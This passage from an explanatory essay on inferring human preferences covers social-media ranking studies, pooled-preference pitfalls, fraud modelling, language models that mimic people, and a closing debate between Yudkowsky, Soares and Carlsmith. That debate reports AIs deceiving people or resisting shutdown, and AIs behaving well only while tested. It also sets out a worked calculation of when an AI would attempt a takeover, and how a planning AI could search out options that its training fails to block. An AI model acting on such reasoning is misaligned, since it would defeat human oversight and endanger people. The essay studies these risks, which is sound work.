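The first term in each line covers the posts the person was glad to see, and the second covers those they saw because they couldn't stop. Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so that the reflective side stays interested for ten posts on average. Making the posts harder to resist then has these effects:

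| p | Posts seen | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement rises until p is about 0.83, where the person gets no benefit from visiting. If p goes any higher, their reflective side decides not to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only p, maximising engagement always reduces the person's benefit to zero. The company would see engagement grow steadily until users suddenly quit.

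The company could also reach 15 posts by leaving p at 0 and making the posts interesting for longer, with q at about 0.93, which would give a benefit of 7.5. The average length of a visit is the same in both cases, so the company can't use it to work out which kind of change it has made. In this example, the company wants only to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from its mistaken model of them.

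Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. But they accept that a post can appeal to impulse and still be worth seeing.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far the two kinds of preference differ on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

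The table shows the effect of ranking tweets by engagement rather than showing the latest ones. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers for the latest tweets varied.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of their opponents | −0.17 |
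| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected, so engagement was some evidence of what they wanted. But it was misleading for political tweets. Participants said they wanted fewer like the ones Twitter had picked, although Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking kept people on the site longer.

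The researchers then re-ranked about twenty tweets per person by what that person said they wanted. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the person's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference could therefore leave people seeing mostly views they already hold.

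That result comes from a small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so a full feed might contain more civil tweets from opponents. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The main comparison is more reliable, because each person judged both selections without knowing which one a tweet came from.

More recent work on X has found similar results. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 users with their answers to a survey about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that X was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, because people often engage with what they disagree with.

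One alternative is to let people state the reward themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users set a weight for each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched the users' values and differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. But stated wishes can also be a poor guide, because people may ask for a feed that suits the person they would like to be and then not read it.

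### Preferences that the system changes

A feed can also change the preferences it is designed to learn. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users in the United States to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. Their party loyalties and feelings towards the other party didn't measurably change. Switching the other way had no comparable effect on people's views.

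Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the accounts people followed. Of the users who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% then followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People keep following such accounts after they turn the algorithm off, so its influence continues.

These shifts are modest and concern only political opinion. They still matter for IRL, because a company would normally treat the accounts someone follows as evidence of their tastes, even though some of those follows result from the company's own earlier choices. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that such choices also partly shaped the chronological feeds they used as their baseline.

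*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats a person's reward function as something that can change and that an AI system can influence, so it is unclear which reward function the system should serve. Suppose a viewer rates documentaries 6 and angry political clips 4, but after a month of watching clips rates clips 8 and documentaries 3. A system maximising the sum of twelve monthly ratings would show clips, because they total 4 + 11 × 8 = 92, while documentaries total 12 × 6 = 72.

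By the viewer's original tastes, a year of documentaries is worth 72 and a year of clips is worth 48. By their later tastes, the documentaries are worth 36 and the clips 96. We can infer both sets of tastes from the viewer's behaviour before and after the change, but we can't infer from it which set should count.

Always serving the original tastes would protect this viewer, but it would also stop a system from introducing someone to opera, which many people dislike at first and later love. A system that considered only the coming month would show documentaries, since 6 is more than 4. It would have no reason to change the viewer's tastes deliberately, but it could still change them by accident.

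### Different people in one dataset

Researchers often pool data from many people because they have too little from each. Suppose half the drivers in a town would accept ten extra minutes of driving for scenery, and the other half wouldn't accept even one. If a scenic road takes five minutes longer than the motorway, half the drivers will use it. A single Boltzmann-rational driver who thinks the scenery is worth exactly five minutes would also use it half the time.

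Suppose roadworks add three minutes to the scenic road, but nobody in the town changes route. If the pooled model uses the commuter's weight from an earlier section, −0.277 per minute, it predicts that the scenic road's share will fall from 50% to 30%. Records of the same drivers over several mornings would reveal the mistake, because each driver always takes the same road.

Without such records, even a simple change can be hard to interpret. Steinhardt and Evans use the example of opinion polls that question different people each time. If Hillary Clinton's support rises by two percentage points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% switched away.

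The Google researchers inferred a separate reward for each region of the world. Rewards learned in one region matched routes in other regions less well, which suggests that drivers' preferences vary from place to place, though differences between road networks could also contribute. The researchers also modelled cars and two-wheelers separately, and suggested inferring rewards for individual drivers as a further step.

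Pooling people's comparisons can hide a serious harm to a minority. Suppose an app asks travellers to compare a rough short cut with a smooth main road, but doesn't record what they are travelling in. The short cut is worth 3 more than the main road to the 60% who drive cars, and 10 less to the 40% who ride mopeds. With β = 1, about 57% of answers favour the short cut. A reward model trained on these answers with the Bradley–Terry formula will score the short cut 0.29 higher than the main road, although it is worth 2.2 less on average across all travellers.

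If the app records the vehicle, it can recommend a different route to each group. But some decisions apply to everyone, such as which of the two roads the council should repair. Somebody then has to weigh a gain to drivers against a loss to riders, and how to do that can't be worked out from their choices alone. A person who chooses less consistently than another may care less about the outcome, or may care just as much and choose more carelessly. Boltzmann rationality fits the choices equally well under either explanation.

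### Evaluation without a true reward

Researchers who test IRL on simulated people can compare the inferred reward with the one they wrote into the simulation. With real people, they have no known reward to compare it with, so they have to evaluate it some other way.

Researchers most often check a learned reward by testing whether it predicts behaviour outside the training data, as Google's researchers did with new trips. This is a good test of a route planner but a weak test of what people want, because the weight on the Nottingham gate and the belief that someone enjoys 99 days of boredom both pass it. A wrong reward is less likely to predict behaviour correctly after the options or prices change, so the field experiments that Rawat and Rust cite are better evidence than a close fit to past choices.

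Evaluators can also ask people directly. Chen and colleagues tested their method on Amazon shopping sessions by people who had also given interviews and completed surveys about their personality and attitudes to shopping. Predictions about the shoppers were at least as accurate when they used descriptions the language model inferred from clicks as when they used descriptions based on the interviews. This is encouraging, but people's accounts of themselves can also be wrong, and a method that agrees with them may share their errors.

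Companies often care mainly about whether the inferred reward is useful. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies IRL to fraud at Ant International, a digital payments company. It treats sequences of payments that ended in fraud as demonstrations. An action consists of the card, the device, the amount, the wait since the last payment and a few other details. The state is the history of payments and whether each succeeded.

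The reward is a weighted sum of features, some of which combine an action with what happened just before it. One such feature is switching to a new card on the same device after the company has rejected a payment as too risky. The researchers used the inferred reward to train a policy that generates artificial sequences of fraudulent payments, which they then added to the training data for the company's fraud detectors.

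In a 30-day trial on live payments, the researchers measured the share of all fraud within the 2% of payments a detector rated most suspicious. The artificial data raised this share from 40.7% to 43.9% for one detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for another. The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented a further $9,738 in losses.

Earlier tests on past data gave more mixed results. The artificial sequences helped the company's main detector more than did extra copies of real fraud or sequences from a policy that simply imitated the fraudsters. But two of the four detectors caught slightly less fraud in the top 2% than they did without artificial data.

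These results are good evidence that the artificial payments resemble real fraud closely enough to be useful, but they don't show that the inferred reward is what fraudsters want. Fraudsters presumably want money, whereas the reward's features describe their methods, such as retrying the same amount on several cards after a rejection. A rule based on that pattern matched 3.95% of fraudulent sequences and 0.25% of legitimate ones, so it can help an analyst decide where to look. But if the company changed how it rejects payments, fraudsters would still want money and might well stop swapping cards, so the inferred reward would predict the wrong behaviour.

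## What this means for human-like AI

A "human-like" AI could be one that behaves as people do, or one whose motives resemble theirs. A simulated patient for training psychiatrists should hesitate, forget and contradict itself as real patients do, but it doesn't have to want to get better. A self-driving car might care about its passengers as a good driver does, but nobody would want it to copy the driver's lapses of attention. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence of similar motives, and researchers have to test for each separately.

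### Predicting choices without a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) predicts what people will do by first inferring a reward. Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues introduced in 2025, predicts people's choices without inferring a reward. They took Meta's Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices.

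A transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw and every response. A transcript of a word test might list strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk", each followed by the key the person pressed to say whether it was a real word. Training raises the probability the model gives to the responses people made. This is behavioural cloning on a large scale, and it works the same way whether a response reflects a preference, a habit or a mistake.

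Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' existing models did, and it also worked with new cover stories and altered tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) later tested it on experiments outside its training data in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. The extra training improved predictions by an average Cohen's d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), a measure that divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small, so the gain is modest, but it suggests that Centaur learned something about people that applies beyond the tasks it trained on.

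These tests replay a real person's session and have the model predict each response in turn. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT*, object that a replay can hide errors that would build up if the model acted alone. Suppose people choosing between four keys usually try all of them early on, but a model acting alone would never try the fourth, and so would never learn that it gives high rewards. In a replay, the transcript shows the person discovering this, so the model correctly predicts that they will press the fourth key again.

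They therefore turned 25 psychological tasks into interactive environments, in which a language model's choices affect what it sees next. To judge how human-like the choices were, they trained a separate neural network on human data for each task and measured the probability it assigned to the model's choices. Giving a model a memory of earlier rounds raised its score, but mainly by making its choices more predictable rather than more human-like.

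If people choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, an agent that always chooses A gets an average log-probability of ln 0.7, or about −0.36. An agent that matches people's percentages gets a worse score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or about −0.61. Researchers therefore need other measures alongside this one to tell whether a model reproduces the variety in people's choices.

### What post-training changes

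A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To find out how post-training affects human-likeness, Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a collection of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They compared base models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo, with their post-trained versions. A model scored better if it gave higher probabilities to people's actual responses.

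Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every direct comparison:

| Purpose of post-training | Average loss of human-likeness (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.11 |
| Reasoning step by step | 0.14 |
| Handling images | 0.07 |

These effects are small, but they have grown. For models trained to follow instructions, the average loss was 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same generations.

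Binz and colleagues found that models' most likely answers matched people's less often after post-training. More definite answers alone would miss the randomness in human behaviour, but they would not cause this drop. The loss was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason correctly overwrites the human biases it had picked up from text. This fits the earlier finding by Bini, Cong and colleagues that advanced models often give rational answers on tasks about beliefs, though neither study isolates the cause.

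Centaur also came from further training, so post-training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. The outcome depends on whether developers train the model to match people's responses or to give correct and helpful ones.

Many researchers try to make an assistant more human-like by telling it whom to imitate. Binz and colleagues tested this by giving models details of each participant, such as age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. These details had almost no effect (−0.02 to 0.02) on predictions of individuals. Such descriptions may still help a model reproduce a group's average answers.

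In *COGGYM*, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning, such as deciding who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome. Larger and newer models matched people's answers better. This is compatible with Binz and colleagues' results, because a new assistant can be more human-like than last year's and still less human-like than its own base model. But on the text experiments, even the best model's average answers explained only 59% of the variation in people's answers, whereas the answers of one half of the participants explained 93% of the variation in the other half's. A model's answers also varied very little when Ying and colleagues repeated a question.

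### Copying people's biases

Although post-training makes assistants less human-like by default, they may still copy people when a prompt describes what people do. *Mimicry Without Understanding* tested this with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, two models from 2024. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that both had exactly the same value.

In one study, the models read that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. They then chose between a fixed amount of one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. The models favoured the fixed amount more when it was in the currency people preferred. This effect weakened when the fixed amount was worth only half as much as the lottery, so how far the models copied people depended on how much value they would give up.

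Copying might be reasonable here, since people could have a good reason to like Tenits. In another study, Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models only that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would prefer the larger amount if the currencies were equal, so this preference is no evidence that people like Tenits more, but the models still favoured Tenits.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also tested loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. Someone who accepts a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $4, but refuses once the loss is $5, gives losses about 1.35 times as much weight as gains. The researchers gave the models one of three scientific reviews, which estimated this ratio at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, and then asked them which coin tosses to accept. The models were more loss-averse after a review with a higher estimate, even when the text described loss aversion as a bias.

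The prompt in that study included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so the models may have been following it. The currency studies did not include this instruction, so they are better evidence of unprompted copying. They are worth repeating with current models.

If we fitted a reward function to a model's choices about coin-toss bets after it had read the first review, we would conclude that it weights losses nearly twice as heavily as gains. The same reward function would predict its choices badly after it had read the third review. A model can therefore reproduce a human bias without a stable motive behind it.

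### Can training on reward produce motives like a person's?

People also learn from something like a reward, and they develop many values, some of which matter only in certain situations. If Turner is right that reward shapes a learner's values without necessarily making it value reward itself, an AI trained to maximise a reward could develop many values too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the risks of advanced AI, guess that AI systems will acquire many shallow drives, rather like a squirrel's. Such an AI would have a jumble of motives, as a person does, but the motives themselves could be entirely different. They make this guess in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

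The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees some reason to expect the motives to overlap. He points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that natural selection could not make early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model learns in its first stage of training what honesty and helpfulness mean, so later training can build motives out of those concepts. But a model can understand honesty well without caring about it.

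In a talk in December 2025, Carlsmith noted that no AI had yet been seen plotting against people because it wanted an alien world. When AIs had deceived people or resisted shutdown, they had mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or surviving. This is some evidence against the idea that their motives are alien, but it isn't strong, because alien motives could also produce ordinary behaviour in ordinary situations.

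Even if training produces values that depend on the situation, a capable agent might not keep them. In the online discussion *Jeremy Gillen's shortform*, Gillen gives the example of someone who doesn't care about money on Tuesdays. On Wednesday, this person will be annoyed at having left free money on the ground and will try to change. Carlsmith doubts that the pressure to become consistent has to be strong. An agent's preferences can be consistent at any one moment and still change over time, and this inconsistency may do too little harm to be worth correcting.

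### Measuring what a language model prefers

A language model's choices also reflect both its preferences and its mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates the two together. Its utility function has weights for the language model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Its behavioural model allows for discounting, looking only one step ahead, imprecise choices, repeating the last action and occasional lapses. Without these allowances, poor planning could look like indifference, as it did for the simulated woman who put off her paper until the last day.

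Abels and colleagues gave language models 24 personas with different priorities and had them play three games. In the first, players contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. In the second, they must raise enough money together to avoid a shared disaster. In the third, they draw on a common resource that can run out. The models also took 15 standard tests of preferences, which mostly examine one motive at a time.

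Preferences estimated from the standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played. Preferences and decision errors estimated from one game helped predict play in the others, so the models' behaviour had some consistency. But the estimated weights varied between games, as we would expect if preferences depended partly on the situation. People's preferences between bets likewise changed when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked them for prices instead of choices.

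The estimated preferences broadly matched the personas, with some exceptions. The method is therefore useful for checking whether an AI acting on someone's behalf follows the priorities it was given. The results provide much less evidence about motives the AI acquired in training, because the researchers supplied the priorities in the prompt. To study those motives, they would have to fit the same model of preferences to the AI's behaviour without a persona and test whether the estimates still apply in very different situations.

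Researchers can put the same language model in the same situation a thousand times, erasing its memory between attempts and changing one detail at a time, which they cannot do with people. This helps to separate random errors from consistent ones. It does not remove the problem that Mindermann and Armstrong identified, because a model that optimises one reward well can still behave exactly like one that optimises the opposite reward badly.

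### Would alien motives be fatal?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. In Carlsmith's summary, they argue that current methods produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives, that the world such an AI wants most would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligence would create that world because it would be able to take over.

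In *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described very smart machines rearranging the world for their own purposes while "we die as a side effect".

Carlsmith accepts much of this for an AI that pursues some long-term outcome as hard as it can, but argues that developers need only an AI that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue by, for example, resisting shutdown or seizing power. Whether an AI goes rogue depends on how much it wants power, how much it dislikes rogue actions, how bad it would find a failed attempt and how satisfied it is with its best obedient option.

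Suppose an AI values its best obedient option at 2, a successful takeover at 10, and a failed one at −20. It also dislikes the act of taking over, which subtracts 4 whether or not it succeeds. With a 50% chance of success, trying is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 − 4 = −9, so the AI obeys. If success is certain, trying is worth 10 − 4 = 6, so it goes rogue. If its dislike subtracted 9 instead of 4, it would obey even when success was certain, because trying would be worth only 1.

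Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. That drive would give the AI a reason to take over, but the AI might not try, because the risk of failure or a dislike of rogue actions can outweigh that reason. Their argument works best for an AI that could take over easily.

Carlsmith also argues that an AI's dislike of rogue actions doesn't have to be exactly right. An AI might care about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. It may still be honest in every case that matters, just as two honest people can disagree about unusual examples. Similarly, image classifiers make mistakes no human would make when someone alters a picture to fool them, yet they recognise most new pictures well enough to be useful.

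The comparison with image classifiers is less reassuring if something is searching for the errors. Suppose an AI has several ways to take over, and its training gives it a 99% chance of rejecting each one, independently of the others. With ten ways, the chance that it rejects them all is about 90%. With 500, it is below 1%. An AI that plans well towards a long-term goal will search for options that its training hasn't taught it to reject, much as optimisation finds the errors in a reward model.

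Carlsmith recognises this problem, which AI safety researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. One hope is that an AI will use honesty as a filter that removes dishonest options, without trying to be as honest as possible. That would stop it from pushing a slightly wrong idea of honesty to extremes, but it would still choose among all the options that passed the filter, including any harmful ones the filter missed.

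In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training because it would have many more options. Carlsmith thinks developers could reduce the gap between an AI's training and the situations it later faces. They could make the AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, test it thoroughly at its new level and then give it more freedom. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real tasks.

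These precautions take time, and they fail if the AI behaves well only because it knows people are testing it. Carlsmith is very worried about this kind of deception and thinks alien motives could cause it. A reader of the essay argues that an AI that cared only about reward would also behave well while it couldn't escape human control, so its good behaviour so far would be weak evidence of what it would do later.

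Carlsmith's reply shows that alien motives alone don't make disaster inevitable. It is most convincing for AIs with few ways to seize power, and Carlsmith hopes these AIs can help researchers make later systems safe. It is much less reassuring about superintelligence, and Carlsmith calls building one with alien drives extremely scary.

More human-like motives wouldn't necessarily be safer. Carlsmith calls a motive human-like if it uses human concepts, so an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would qualify if its concept of a paperclip matched ours. Even an AI with ordinary human motives might be hard to control, since people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, and few of us would trust any one person with unlimited power. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes nevertheless treats people's innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point,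 because a sufficiently human-like AI could probably do whatever good people can. Nobody yet knows how to write the code for such drives.

### Aiming at norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, argues that an AI should instead follow norms suited to its role, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. An accountant, for example, must be competent, keep a client's affairs private and refuse to falsify the books, even if the client would like them falsified. The accountant doesn't need to share the client's motives or know everything the client values.

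Following norms would make some of the problems with inferring rewards less urgent. A navigation app can follow norms such as giving honest travel times, taking no secret payments from cafés and letting the driver choose, without deciding whether her morning pastry is a pleasure or a lapse in self-control. It also doesn't need to measure every driver's values on one scale, because people who want very different things can often agree on how an app should treat them.

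But norms can't replace preferences entirely. An assistant's main duty is to help, so it must still work out what the person wants. If the driver asks for "a nice way home", the app can't learn from a rule about honesty whether she means the river road. Norms can limit what the app does with its guess, for example by requiring it to ask before adding half an hour to her trip.

Defenders of reward could also treat norms as preferences about conduct. A designer can often write these into a reward function as penalties for breaking the norms, if the state records enough of the past. But this does not show that we should find the norms by inferring one person's reward. A client's choices may show that the client would welcome fraud, but the accountant's duty to refuse comes from an agreement that also protects lenders, employees and the public.

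Reaching such an agreement could be harder than the proposal suggests. Professions have developed their norms over generations, and some of those norms served their members better than the public. AI companies could write the rules for their own products and consult only the people they choose. People who disagree most, for instance about whether an assistant should help with a legal but risky choice, may not accept any common rule. Somebody then has to decide whose view prevails, as when a reward model combines conflicting preferences.

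Developers would still have to train AIs to follow the norms, so they would face the problem of honesty and schmonesty again. An AI that learns about confidentiality from examples might learn either never to reveal a client's secrets or never to reveal them when the client could find out. If the client could have found out in every example, both rules fit the training data equally well.
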